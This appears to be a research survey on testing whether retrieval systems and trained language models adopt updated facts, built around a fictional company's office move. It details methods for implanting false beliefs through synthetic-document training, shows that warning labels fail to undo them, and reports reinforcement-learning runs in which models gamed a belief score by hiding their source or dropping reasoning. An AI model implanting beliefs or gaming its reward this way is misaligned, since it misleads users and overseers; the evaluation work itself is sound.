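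The right answer about Korvane's move is known throughout, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide what the model ought to think. An evaluator can prepare four conversations of equal length. The first is about something unrelated, and the second discusses Brennick without mentioning the head office. In the third, a user insists that the head office is in Brennick but gives no evidence. The fourth contains a genuine notice of a move to Pelmar. After each conversation, the evaluator asks the system to name the head office's city and address a letter to the office. The unrelated conversation shows how much the answers vary without any relevant discussion.

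### Keeping, revising and ignoring

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents BeliefTrack, a test in which software can calculate the right belief after every message. In one task, a model has to work out a hidden rule about three numbers. Suppose the candidates are "the numbers ascend" and "the numbers add up to more than 10". The model first learns that 2, 4, 9 fits the rule, which is consistent with both candidates. It then learns that 9, 4, 2 does not fit, which eliminates the second. If a later message corrects this, so that 9, 4, 2 does fit, the model has to drop the first candidate and bring back the second. In the other task, the model has to find the fault in an electrical circuit from instrument readings.

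The test counts three kinds of failure. In a failed stay, the model does not hold the right belief when new evidence only repeats what it knows. In a failed update, it does not reach the right belief after a correction. In a failed isolation, it succeeds on a conversation but fails on the same conversation with irrelevant pressure added, such as an appeal to authority. The table shows failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B before and after reinforcement learning on the number task alone.

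| Failure | Numbers, before | Numbers, after | Circuits, before | Circuits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed stay | 47.0% | 6.0% | 43.2% | 20.0% |
| Failed update | 60.0% | 8.0% | 62.7% | 21.4% |
| Failed isolation | 83.7% | 18.6% | 95.4% | 34.9% |

A case counts as failed if any of three runs fails, so the rates are higher than what a user would typically experience. If runs were independent, a 60% failure rate would mean that about 26% of single runs fail. Larger models did better but still made mistakes. GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 20.0% in the number task with irrelevant pressure.

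Corrections failed more often when they came long after the original mistake, and appeals to authority harmed performance more than flattery or time pressure did. Instructions to track the evidence carefully helped little. Training with a reward based on the overlap between the model's set of candidates and the correct set worked better. This training also reduced failed isolation, even though its examples contained no irrelevant pressure. Unlike structure-aware training, it rewarded the model for accepting corrections as well as for holding firm.

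The tasks are artificial, and real conversations do not come with labels that separate evidence from noise. *Lost with a Map* (2026) found a related problem in ordinary dialogue tasks such as booking. When users changed their minds, both the old and new requests continued to influence the model, which did not reliably select the current one or act on it. A model can therefore retain a correction and still fail to use it. *BayesBench* (2026) shows that a model can give a correct final answer even if its belief changed unreasonably along the way, so testing the belief after every few turns is worthwhile.

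### Running the tests on both routes

In a retrieval system, the evaluator should first add each contrary passage to the store, so that the search ranks it against Korvane's notice. The evaluator should then put the passage and the notice directly into the prompt to test the generator alone. For the trained model, the evaluator should put the same passage into the prompt without the notice. The instructions and the passage's position should stay the same.

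Even then, the two systems face different conflicts. In the retrieval system, an old brochure that gives Brennick contradicts another document but agrees with the weights. In the trained model, the brochure contradicts a fact that training has put in the weights, though traces of the old fact may remain there too. The anonymous post about Pelmar is a more even test because neither system has an earlier belief in Pelmar.

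For neighbour scores, the retrieval system should run a new search for every question, because supplying the notice each time would make the belief look better connected than it is in actual use.

In long conversations, the evaluator should send the same user messages to the retrieval system and the trained system, and let each write its own replies. Each test question should be asked in a separate copy of the conversation. The evaluator should also log whether the retrieval system searches again before its final answer. If it relies instead on a notice it found fifty messages earlier, the software may already have removed that notice to save space.

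An assistant with its own memory can also save a user's false remark as a new entry. A retrieval system that does this could answer correctly throughout the first conversation and still give the false answer, "Brennick", in the next. Each test should therefore start from a fresh copy of the store and end with the same question in a new conversation. A trained model without such a memory would start that conversation without the remark.

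## Comparing how firmly prompted and trained facts are held

When a user tells a retrieval system to doubt its information, the system can look back at Korvane's notice in its prompt, but a model trained on the move has no such notice. This difference affects how firmly each system holds the new fact and makes the two hard to compare fairly.

Slocum and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, implanting the same false facts in one model by prompting it, editing its weights and training it on documents. They measured belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. A belief is deep if the model uses it in related tasks, still holds it under scrutiny, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

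### Three ways to implant 24 facts

The 24 facts range in plausibility from events after the training cutoff to egregious falsehoods. Each has a description of several paragraphs. The description for the claim that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios adds an invented researcher, a study of 14 million trades and a hedge fund that improved its predictions by 23%. The descriptions also specify consequences that the fact alone leaves open, such as whether a year would last longer if gravity weakened with the cube of distance. Slocum and colleagues implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that newer ones have since surpassed.

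For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts, each meant to be as convincing as possible. The comparison used the prompt that worked best on a test in which the model sees the true and false descriptions together and chooses the more likely one. This gives prompting a better chance than a single ordinary prompt would.

The weight-editing method was AlphaEdit, which changes one short association at a time, such as raising the usual baking temperature for cakes from 350 °F to 450 °F. Using it meant splitting each description into single-sentence edits. If a sentence was too short, the model could not connect it to the rest of the story, and if it was too long, the edit attached to the wrong words. AlphaEdit's poor results are therefore weak evidence about how well it would make a simple change like Korvane's.

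Their version of synthetic document finetuning has three steps:

1. A language model lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and thinks of specific documents for each type. It then writes them and revises them once. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
2. The researchers put a fixed tag at the start of every document and add 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the trained model brings up the implanted fact in conversations that have little to do with it.
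3. They train a LoRA adapter to predict the text, but not the tag.

Writing the documents for one fact cost about $80 with Claude Haiku 3.5. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Stating the fact clearly and without contradicting its description mattered more than making the documents look realistic. Varying the documents had little effect on answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in indirect ones.

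### Use in related tasks

The three tests of use were practical tasks, questions about consequences, and Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from guessed quantities. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450 °F might allow for faster oven wear when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

Prompted and document-trained models both used the implanted facts widely in these tests, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. The main exception was the egregious facts, which both prompted and document-trained models used less in practical tasks. When asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, both cited the invented Fibonacci research, while the AlphaEdit model gave general arguments for and against. Document-trained models also used the facts when questioned in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

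A language model judged whether each answer fitted the implanted fact or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. Under the judge's instructions, an answer that mentioned neither version generally counted as belief in the true fact in questions about consequences, but as ambiguous in Fermi estimates. A higher score on Fermi estimates than on consequence questions would therefore not show that the implanted belief had generalized further.

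*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts these tests to beliefs about reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a loophole. It adds a test of whether the model rates its own examples of reward hacking more favourably after the training. This test is useful when a belief concerns how the model should behave, because the model could repeat the belief without applying it to its own actions.

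### Resistance to scrutiny

Slocum and colleagues challenged the models in three ways. They used a system message that read "You were just finetuned on something false" and instructed the model to answer from common sense and first principles. They asked the model to find the errors in a text that supported the implanted fact. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the fact over four turns.

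Document-trained beliefs mostly survived all three challenges, while prompted ones often did not. In August 2022, 59% of Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution. The implanted false fact was that it passed by 52% to 48%. After the system message, the prompted model answered that voters had defeated the amendment, while the document-trained model repeated that it had passed. In the debate, the document-trained model defended the false result with details about rural turnout. The prompted model apologised and called its account problematic, but never gave the true result.

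Egregious facts were again the exception. A model trained to believe in cubic gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Neither prompting nor document training did well on egregious facts when the model compared the true and false descriptions side by side. These facts also needed more varied training documents. For an invented programming custom, belief on open questions fell from 80% to 50% when the model was trained repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of on 40,000 different ones.

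The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B and tried four ways of extending its reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens. None consistently weakened the model's belief, and it changed sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that reasoning training may not reward a model for questioning what it already believes. Larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, held the implanted facts at least as firmly as smaller ones. GPT-4.1 also held implanted facts firmly after training on invented chats, but all these models are older than the current frontier.

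Documents were much more effective than arguments at changing trained beliefs. When a simulated web search returned the true description, document-trained models often gave up the implanted fact. The original model was about as likely to abandon a true fact when the search returned the false description, so this doesn't show that the implanted belief was especially weak. A model asked about Korvane can keep answering "Tallis" through a long argument and still switch to "Brennick" after reading one old web page.

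### What a truth probe measures

A linear truth probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden state to estimate whether a statement is true. For a hidden state h, it calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Researchers choose w and b by training the probe on statements labelled true or false, without changing the language model. They then test the probe on other statements. Slocum and colleagues used 200 labelled answers about simple categories, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant. They took the layer 35 hidden state at the last token and checked that the probe also worked on other sets of simple statements.

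They then gave the probe two answers about each implanted fact and counted a success only if it classified the implanted answer as true and the original as false. For Korvane, it would have to classify Tallis as true and Brennick as false. Prompted and document-trained facts both scored well, except for the egregious ones. The probe therefore did not distinguish the facts that survived challenge from those that did not. However, when the researchers added the system message about false training, the probe's score fell more for prompted facts.

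Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter test, which they call adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and added 20 topics that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to separate true statements from false ones, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every topic. Their summary explains that a probe that succeeds here suggests the model's hidden states still distinguish the implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probe identified most of the false facts, but with document training it missed all the after-cutoff facts and three of the five before-cutoff ones.

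The difference the probe detected may partly reflect the style of the training documents rather than disbelief. The invented documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages did, and one part of the probe responded to whether something was normal or unusual. Another part responded to hypothetical scenarios. The researchers included 20 implanted true facts from the same kind of document to keep the probe from relying on style. When they left these facts out, the probe caught more of the before-cutoff facts.

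Contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trains a probe without labels. It uses a statement x⁺, such as "Korvane's head office is in Tallis", and its negation x⁻. Since exactly one of them is true, the method looks for a probe that minimises

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. The researchers also subtract the average hidden state of the positive statements from each positive one, and do the same for the negative statements, so that the probe can't simply detect the negation.

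However, negating a statement also reverses properties other than its truth, such as whether the notice in the prompt supports it and whether most people would agree with it. A probe for either property could have a loss near zero without tracking what the model believes. The loss also doesn't indicate which end of the scale means "true", so the researcher has to determine that another way.

Labelled probes can produce similar errors. If Korvane's notice is in the prompt, the statement about Tallis matches a sentence in it, and the probe may respond to that match. An evaluator can test for this by adding a reliable warning that the notice is forged. If the model's answer changes but the probe's score does not, the probe is probably tracking something other than belief.

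The training can also affect the probe's accuracy. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that such training makes true and false statements harder to separate with a linear probe. An evaluator should therefore retest the probe on ordinary facts in each trained model before using it on the new fact.

### Training a model to accept facts in its prompt

Document training normally needs a new run for each fact or set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid this by training one model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. Their method, prompt-conditioned training, leaves the fact outside the weights but changes how the model responds to it.

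Each training example puts a false fact between tags in the prompt and follows it with a document that assumes the fact is true. The model learns to predict only the document. The main Qwen3-8B model trained on 1,025 facts with up to 500 documents each. The researchers also included true facts so the model wouldn't learn to treat tagged facts as false. The model also trained on ordinary requests with no fact or an irrelevant one, and so learned to answer normally when the tagged fact didn't matter.

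They then tested the model on facts it had not trained on. Their main score counts an answer only if the model acts on the fact and never names the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. They report that belief on simple questions rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The last two figures may include answers that named the prompt, because a stricter count elsewhere in the paper gives about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000.

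Adding facts helped more than adding documents about the same facts. With 40 training facts, raising documents per fact from 100 to 500 increased belief only from 0.28 to 0.32. The effect carried over to false claims from other datasets, though at a lower level. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the facts, but it acted on them without naming the prompt at most 20% of the time. The good results on the small model may therefore not extend to more capable models.

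The researchers compared this model with 25 others, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. The prompt-conditioned model did nearly as well as them on questions about consequences and on Fermi estimates, except for facts dated after the cutoff. It did worse on practical tasks, where it mentioned the prompt much more often.

The prompt-conditioned model also held the fact less firmly when challenged. In one test, the user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted the fact, without quoting any. The original model still asserted the fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, and the prompt-conditioned model did so in 47%. Models trained on a single fact kept asserting it more often than the prompt-conditioned model. They were also better at answering questions that assumed the true version, such as a question about ferry routes in New York when the implanted fact put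 the city in the Himalayas.

But training on a single fact had a worse side effect. The researchers asked whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original model gave them an average 0.8% probability of being real. This rose to 34.3% in the models trained on one fact each, and to 11.6% in the prompt-conditioned model. Confidence in real things hardly changed. Documents that confidently stated one falsehood had apparently made the models more likely to accept other unfamiliar names as real. An evaluator who tests a trained fact should therefore include some invented companies among the controls.

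### Reading signs of doubt inside the model

Because a model can learn to follow a fact without believing it, Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of doubt in its hidden states. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a hidden state would lead the model to produce. A matrix J approximates how changes to a given layer's hidden state h affect the final layer, and the model's output step turns Jh into a ranking of possible words.

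They counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count just after the model has read the fact, across layers 16 to 28.

| Model | Fact in the prompt | Words of falsity among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one fact | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
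| Trained on documents about one fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned | False | 0.013 |

The prompt-conditioned model showed barely more signs of doubt about false facts than about true ones. The researchers got the same result when they fitted a separate lens to each trained model, so the drop did not happen simply because the original lens no longer suited those models.

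But the training also reduced signs of doubt more generally. For a different set of false statements, placed in the prompt without tags, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained models. Some of the effect may therefore come from the trained models being less likely to flag any false statement in the prompt. The count also didn't predict which facts the prompt-conditioned model would keep under pressure, since the correlation across facts was only 0.03. A model could also go along with a statement as fiction without any word for "false" ranking highly.

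### Training against the measure

The prompt-conditioned model still sometimes attributed a fact to "the provided facts" before using it, so Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 if the model acted as though the fact were true and never named the prompt as the source, and 0 otherwise. A model can earn this reward by treating the fact as its own knowledge or by just not mentioning where it got the fact.

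Their failed attempts show how easily a model can score high on belief without holding the fact as its own. An early reward gave credit to answers that referred to the prompt indirectly. The belief score reached 0.95, but 78 to 93% of the answers to direct questions that expressed belief cited the prompt. In another run, the model stopped writing almost any reasoning and scored a perfect 1.0.

After the final version of the training, the model cited the prompt as its source less often and kept facts through two rebuttals in 55% of conversations, up from 47%. Its score on questions that assumed the true version fell slightly. The training may therefore have changed how the model reported its source more than how firmly it held the fact. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, although they used different types of question for their main tests. To trust a score, an evaluator should keep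 at least one kind of test out of the reward and check that results on that test improve too.

### Whether the scrutiny tests are fair

Challenging a model after implanting a fact can help distinguish belief from pretence. Slocum and colleagues told one model to pretend that a false description was true, and it did well on direct questions. But it did badly when told to scrutinise its beliefs, and it was less willing than a document-trained model to give a subtle or before-cutoff falsehood when the answer would cause harm. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that even document-trained beliefs might be role-play, and that it is unclear how much they depend on context.

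But the challenges are not equally hard for both models. A prompted model told that it has learned something false can find a likely source of the error in its prompt. A document-trained model given the same warning cannot look up where a fact came from. If the prompted model gives up the fact, it may simply be responding reasonably to doubts about the fact's only source.

Suppose a system's weights favour Brennick over Tallis as the office's location by 9 to 1. It then reads a notice naming Tallis, and it expects such notices to be right 99% of the time. The odds become 11 to 1 in favour of Tallis, a probability of about 92%. Now suppose a message says there is a 50% chance that the notice is worthless, meaning that it was equally likely to name either city. The notice would then name Tallis 74.5% of the time if the office were there and 25.5% of the time if it were in Brennick. The probability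 of Tallis falls to about 24.5%, so a system that weighed the evidence correctly would go back to Brennick.

This objection doesn't explain all of the difference. Belief in prompted facts also fell substantially when the instruction only asked the model to scrutinise its knowledge, without mentioning false training. The model often abandoned these facts in debates too, where the opponent attacked the claim rather than the prompt. In both cases, though, the prompted model still had the true fact in its weights. The tests show that the old belief survived, which matters to anyone who relies on the new one, but they don't show that the model was wrong to return to it, especially as the implanted facts were false.

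The document-trained models' firmness also had a drawback. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The models could recognise this warning when asked about a document's reliability, but they still came to believe all but the egregious facts about as strongly as they did without it. A developer who trains a model on Korvane's notice and later finds that it was forged can't expect a general warning about bad sources to undo what the model learned.

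The prompted condition also differs from a real retrieval system because the fact was in the system prompt. In a separate comparison, the system prompt was the least persuasive place to put a description, and simulated web search results were the most persuasive. A system that retrieves Korvane's notice as a dated search result might therefore hold the move more firmly than the prompted models held their facts.

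Sutradhar and Roger's main score raises a related problem. It counts "according to the notice, Tallis" as a failure, which makes sense for their purpose of making a model treat the fact as its own knowledge. But if belief is defined as a disposition of the whole system, an answer that cites its source and acts on the fact is a success. Evaluators should report how often a system acts on the fact and, separately, how often it does so without citing a source.

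A fairer test would use two kinds of challenge. In one, the user expresses a general doubt but gives no reason to distrust the notice, so both systems should keep answering "Tallis". In the other, Korvane announces that the notice was forged and that the head office never left Brennick, so both systems should give up Tallis, and holding it more firmly is worse. The evaluator should also test both systems by expressing the same general doubt about companies that never moved. If a system abandons those companies' locations as often as it abandons Tallis, its answer about Korvane is weak evidence that the way it learned of the move made a difference.

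## Checking whether a new fact replaces the old one

A model that gives the new answer to a question may still accept the old one as correct. Davidson and colleagues trained models on facts they had invented, then rewrote every training sentence with a different answer and continued training. The models soon produced only the new answer, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they said yes to both. The new training text never stated that the old answer was wrong, and real announcements often don't either.

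GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a weaker form of the problem. Davidson and colleagues asked them whether a song held a given rank on the American singles chart in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that rank a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The models had learned all these charts in their original training, so this may be ordinary confusion between similar weeks rather than a failed update.

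### Four classes of response

An evaluator can label each response "new" if it gives only Tallis as the current location, "old" if it gives only Brennick, "mixed" if it gives both as current, and "other" if it does anything else, such as naming a third city or refusing to answer. "Tallis, having moved from Brennick" is "new" because it mentions Brennick only as a past location. If the test asks a separate yes-or-no question about each city, the evaluator should score the two answers together, so that a yes to both counts as "mixed".

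Suppose a system responds to requests about Korvane as follows.

| Request | Response | Class |
|---|---|---|
| In which city is Korvane's head office? | Tallis | New |
| What city does Korvane have its head office in? | Tallis, having moved from Brennick | New |
| Korvane head office: | Tallis | New |
| Is the head office in Tallis? Is it in Brennick? | Yes to both | Mixed |
| Address a letter to the head office. | A street in Tallis, but Brennick's country | Mixed |
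| Plan a train journey to a meeting at the head office. | The route ends in Brennick | Old |
| Which airport is nearest to the head office? | "I don't know" | Other |

An evaluator who asked only the three direct questions would report complete success, but a user who followed the travel plan would arrive in the wrong country. One wrong route could be a chance error, so the evaluator should request the route in several wordings. If most of the routes end in Brennick, the system states the new fact but plans with the old one. The evaluator should report results for direct questions and tasks separately.

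*STALE* (2026) found the same split in assistants that remember their users. It asks three questions about each of 400 scenarios in which later information makes a memory out of date without directly contradicting it. According to *TRACE* (2026), which reuses the test, the questions check whether the assistant recognises that the memory is outdated, rejects a question that assumes it is still true, and acts on the new situation. Assistants that recognised an outdated memory did not always act on the new situation, and they often accepted questions that assumed the memory was still true.

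### MemoryAgentBench's conflict task

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench. Its FactConsolidation task tests whether a new fact replaces the old one in a store, using the false replacements from MQuAKE. The system reads a long numbered list of facts in pieces. A true fact comes before its replacement, which has a higher number. In one list, statement 158 gives New Delhi as the capital of India, and statement 341 gives Grosseto, a town in Italy. Some questions need one fact and others need a chain of several. The prompt includes the rule that newer facts have larger numbers and an instruction to resolve conflicts by finding the newest.

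The lists range from about 6,000 to 262,000 tokens. On the longest, GPT-5-mini correctly answered 78% of single-fact questions and 28% of chain questions. No other system in the main comparison exceeded 60% on single-fact questions or 7% on chain questions. Mem0, a commercial memory system, scored 18% and 2%. Hu and colleagues call the ability they tested selective forgetting and conclude that all the systems are poor at it. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in their study.

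In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (October 2026), Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined what these scores measure. They wrote a program that follows the rule in the prompt without using a language model. It splits each statement into subject, relation and object, keeps only the latest object for each subject and relation, and answers by looking up the fact or following a chain of facts. They developed it on the shortest list and ran it unchanged on the other three.

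The program correctly answered 80.25% of the 800 questions overall and 74.5% of those from the three lists not used to develop it. It got 94.0% of the single-fact questions and 66.5% of the chain questions right. Most single-fact questions therefore require only careful record-keeping.

Of the program's 158 errors, 67 were on questions whose official answer depends on a statement that a later statement had replaced. For example, one question asks for the capital of the country where the footballer Rogério Ceni's sport began. The chain of statements leads to India, and the official answer is New Delhi, although statement 341 had replaced New Delhi with Grosseto as the capital. A system that followed the instructions perfectly would answer Grosseto and be marked wrong. The longest list has 34 such questions among its 100 chain questions, so a system that applied the rule perfectly would score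 only about 66% on those 100.

The audit also ran three other systems on every question. The table shows their accuracy on the questions the program solved and on the 67 with doubtful answers.

| System | Solved by the program | Doubtful official answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.7% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.6% | 11.9% |
| Keyword search with GPT-4o-mini | 41.6% | 6.0% |

The doubtful questions account for 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors. But nearly half of its errors were on questions that the program solved, mostly on the longest list, so the task also exposes real failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test any system with a structured store, and all 800 questions come from just four lists.

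The benchmark's scoring can also hide failures because it accepts any response that contains the official answer. A mixed response such as "Tallis or Brennick" would count as correct.

### Stores that keep only the last entry

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much removing old entries helps, using the single-fact questions on the shortest list. An append-only store, which keeps every statement, scored 0.58. With the same search method and the same language model answering, a last-entry-wins store, which replaces the previous statement about the same subject and relation, scored 0.89. The paper's own more elaborate method, also called TEPA, scored 0.89 as well.

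The simple rule failed when the agent wasn't told about the change. In another experiment, an agent had to choose a software tool, and the right choice changed partway through. The last-entry-wins store recorded only successes, so it kept recommending the old tool until the agent succeeded with another. It was right 21% of the time after the change, no better than the append-only store and worse than no memory (31%). TEPA also counts failures against an entry and withdraws it after several, and it reached 95%. Zhou and colleagues designed this experiment to show the weakness their method addresses, so the gap may differ in other settings.

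A test that states the rule in advance therefore measures whether a system can apply the rule to labelled facts. A system that fails probably can't manage a real store of facts, but one that passes may still not recognise when a fact has changed. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) describes the conflict task as pure recall, because the task never triggers the operations that the tested systems use to replace or delete memories.

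Real documents are also harder to match. One notice may refer to "Korvane" and another to "the Tallis-based instrument maker", and the rule works only if the software recognises that both are about the same fact. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini extracted both needed facts for only 34 of 100 chain questions. It often failed because it had merged different relations. Applying the highest-number rule to these extractions lowered accuracy from 9% to 4%.

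Even with perfect matching, the last entry to arrive may not be the most recent information. If an employee uploads an old brochure after Korvane's notice, a store that keeps the last entry goes back to Brennick. A store can also mark an entry as outdated but not use that mark when searching. *StaleBench* (2026) reports that the memory system Graphiti marks outdated facts when new ones arrive, but its default search doesn't use the marks.

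An evaluator can run the conflict task with and without the instruction about numbers, and report the simple rule's score alongside the system's scores. The drop in the system's score without the instruction shows how much it relied on being told which fact was newer.

### Old and new entries retrieved together

A system can also give an old answer after finding the new one. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases with conversations in which a user changes a preference and later asks something that depends on the new one. It recorded whether each memory system retrieved the old preference, the new one or both. The table shows how often each happened and, in brackets, how often Qwen3-8B then answered correctly.

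| Memory system | Only the old one | Only the new one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 1% (25%) | 0.3% (0%) | 99% (24%) |
| LightMem | 71% (12%) | 1% (0%) | 24% (35%) |
| Mem0 | 4% (0%) | 28% (53%) | 67% (26%) |

LightMem usually failed to find the new preference, so it needs better search or better updating of its store. A-Mem almost always found it but answered correctly only a quarter of the time, so better search would hardly help. Mem0 was half as accurate when it retrieved the old preference along with the new one. This suggests the old entry lowered accuracy, although the two groups contain different questions and one may be harder.

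Accuracy also depends on which model answers. When given the whole conversation instead of selected memories, Qwen3-8B was right 28% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 78%. Asking "Are you sure?" after the answer lowered DeepSeek's accuracy on this task in all four set-ups that Xiang and colleagues tried.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar problem with keyword search. For 496 of the 800 questions, the retrieved text contained every statement the program had used, but the language model answered only 262 of those questions correctly.

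For Korvane, the evaluator can ask the generator the same questions twice, first with only the notice and then with the old entry added. The drop in accuracy measures the harm of leaving the old entry in the store.

### Old answers after weight updates

Weights have no old entry to delete. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of "Tallis" but may do little to lower that of "Brennick". Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, describe this with a margin,

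m = log p(new answer) − log p(old answer).

The margin is negative before the update and should be positive afterwards. Let γ be its value just after the update, and suppose later training changes the weights by Δ. The new answer stays ahead if

γ > −⟨∇m, Δ⟩ + (κ/2)‖Δ‖².

Here ∇m is the direction in weight space that increases the margin fastest, and κ is an upper bound on how sharply the margin curves near the updated weights. Nobody knows Δ in advance, so a developer's only options are to increase γ and reduce κ.

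The CoRSA method trains a LoRA adapter on the new answer and adds a loss that favours the new answer over the old one. At each step, it also finds the small change to the adapter that would do the most damage, and trains the adapter to withstand it.

The researchers compared CoRSA with ordinary LoRA training, the weight-editing method MEMIT, and F-Learning, which makes the model forget the old fact before it learns the new one. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on CounterFact. The first three columns classify responses to reworded prompts after one round of updates. The last column gives the share of cases in which the old answer came back after they then trained the model on MQuAKE's facts.

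| Method | New | Old | Neither | Old answer returned later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 25.3% | 9.8% | 64.9% | 17.1% |
| MEMIT | 27.0% | 8.6% | 64.5% | 12.7% |
| F-Learning | 28.7% | 7.1% | 64.2% | 10.5% |
| CoRSA | 39.7% | 1.3% | 59.0% | 7.7% |

All four methods scored 97 to 98% on the prompts used for training, so a test with those prompts would have shown almost none of this. CoRSA nearly eliminated old answers at first, but some returned after later training. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, old answers returned in 3.7% of cases with CoRSA and 11.5% with LoRA.

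The "neither" column matters most for judging replacement. With CoRSA, the model gave the old answer in only 1.3% of cases, but it gave the new one less than half the time. A low rate of old answers is therefore weak evidence of a successful update. The rates also vary between datasets. With LoRA, the model still gave the old answer after the first round in 9.8% of cases on CounterFact but only 3.6% on MQuAKE.

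These figures cover only answers the models produced, so they would miss the problem Davidson and colleagues found, in which a model produces the new answer but still accepts the old one. Asking a CoRSA-trained model the yes-or-no questions would be useful, since CoRSA training directly opposes the old answer.

### When the old answer is correct

An update that removes Brennick from every answer has gone too far, because Brennick is still correct for dates before the move. *PACMI* (2026) offers a simple pattern, with three questions about each change. For Korvane, they could be:

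- **Current state.** "Where is Korvane's head office?" The answer is Tallis.
- **Outdated premise.** "Which tram goes from Brennick station to Korvane's head office?" The system should point out that the office has moved.
- **Past state.** "Where was the head office a year before the move?" The answer is Brennick.

The notice also has to make clear whether it reports a change or corrects a mistake. If Korvane announces that its head office was never in Brennick, Brennick is the wrong answer for every date.

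Deleting old entries from a store makes questions about the past harder to answer. The generator may still be able to answer questions about Brennick from its original training. But if Korvane moves again, from Tallis to Pelmar, and the store deletes the Tallis entry, no part of the system has a record of the years in Tallis. TEPA moves withdrawn entries to an archive, which prevents this loss only if the system searches the archive for questions about the past.

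The order of the training text affects whether a model can answer questions about what was true in a given year. When Zhao and Zhu trained small models on invented biographies in date order, the models answered well about the latest period but poorly about earlier years, even though every sentence included its year. In date order, neighbouring records of a person usually name the same employer, so a model can predict the employer without using the year. Shuffling the records put different employers close together, and the models then learned to use the year.

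The models trained on shuffled records took longer to update, though. Zhao and Zhu shuffled only the older records and kept the recent ones in order. Their model, with 110 million parameters, answered well about both past and present, and it needed 16 to 44% fewer training steps per update than a model trained on fully shuffled records. A model trained on each notice as it arrives may answer with the latest city whatever year the question names.

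### One sequence of changes for both routes

Most of these tests suit only one route, but an evaluator can test both with the same series of dated documents. In *Harness the Memory*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with MemoryAgentBench's conflict task, giving identical histories to seven kinds of external store and to a model that learned them through an adapter. With Qwen3-8B, the adapter scored 0.26 and the stores between 0.24 and 0.44. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the adapter scored 0.17 and the stores between 0.27 and 0.32. These scores depend on the task's doubtful answers and come from only one way of training the adapter.

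A sequence for Korvane could have four steps.

| Step | Document received | Head office now | Question about the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notice of March 2025: move from Brennick to Tallis | Tallis | January 2025: Brennick |
| 2 | Notice of June 2026: move from Tallis to Pelmar | Pelmar | December 2025: Tallis |
| 3 | Brochure from 2023 that gives Brennick | Pelmar | December 2025: Tallis |
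| 4 | Notice of October 2026: return from Pelmar to Tallis | Tallis | August 2026: Pelmar |

At each step, the retrieval system stores the document and the other model trains on it before the next document arrives. The text keeps its date for both systems, and neither is told how to resolve conflicts. After each step, the evaluator asks both systems the same direct questions, paired yes-or-no questions, travel tasks and questions about the past, each in a new conversation.

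A store that always uses whatever arrived last will answer wrongly after the brochure in step 3. The brochure could also cause the trained model to answer wrongly, because training on it makes "Brennick" more probable however old the brochure is. Step 4 makes "Tallis" correct again, which is hard for a model that an earlier update trained to avoid that answer. A system that never accepted Pelmar would still answer "Tallis" at this step, but it would fail the question about August 2026.

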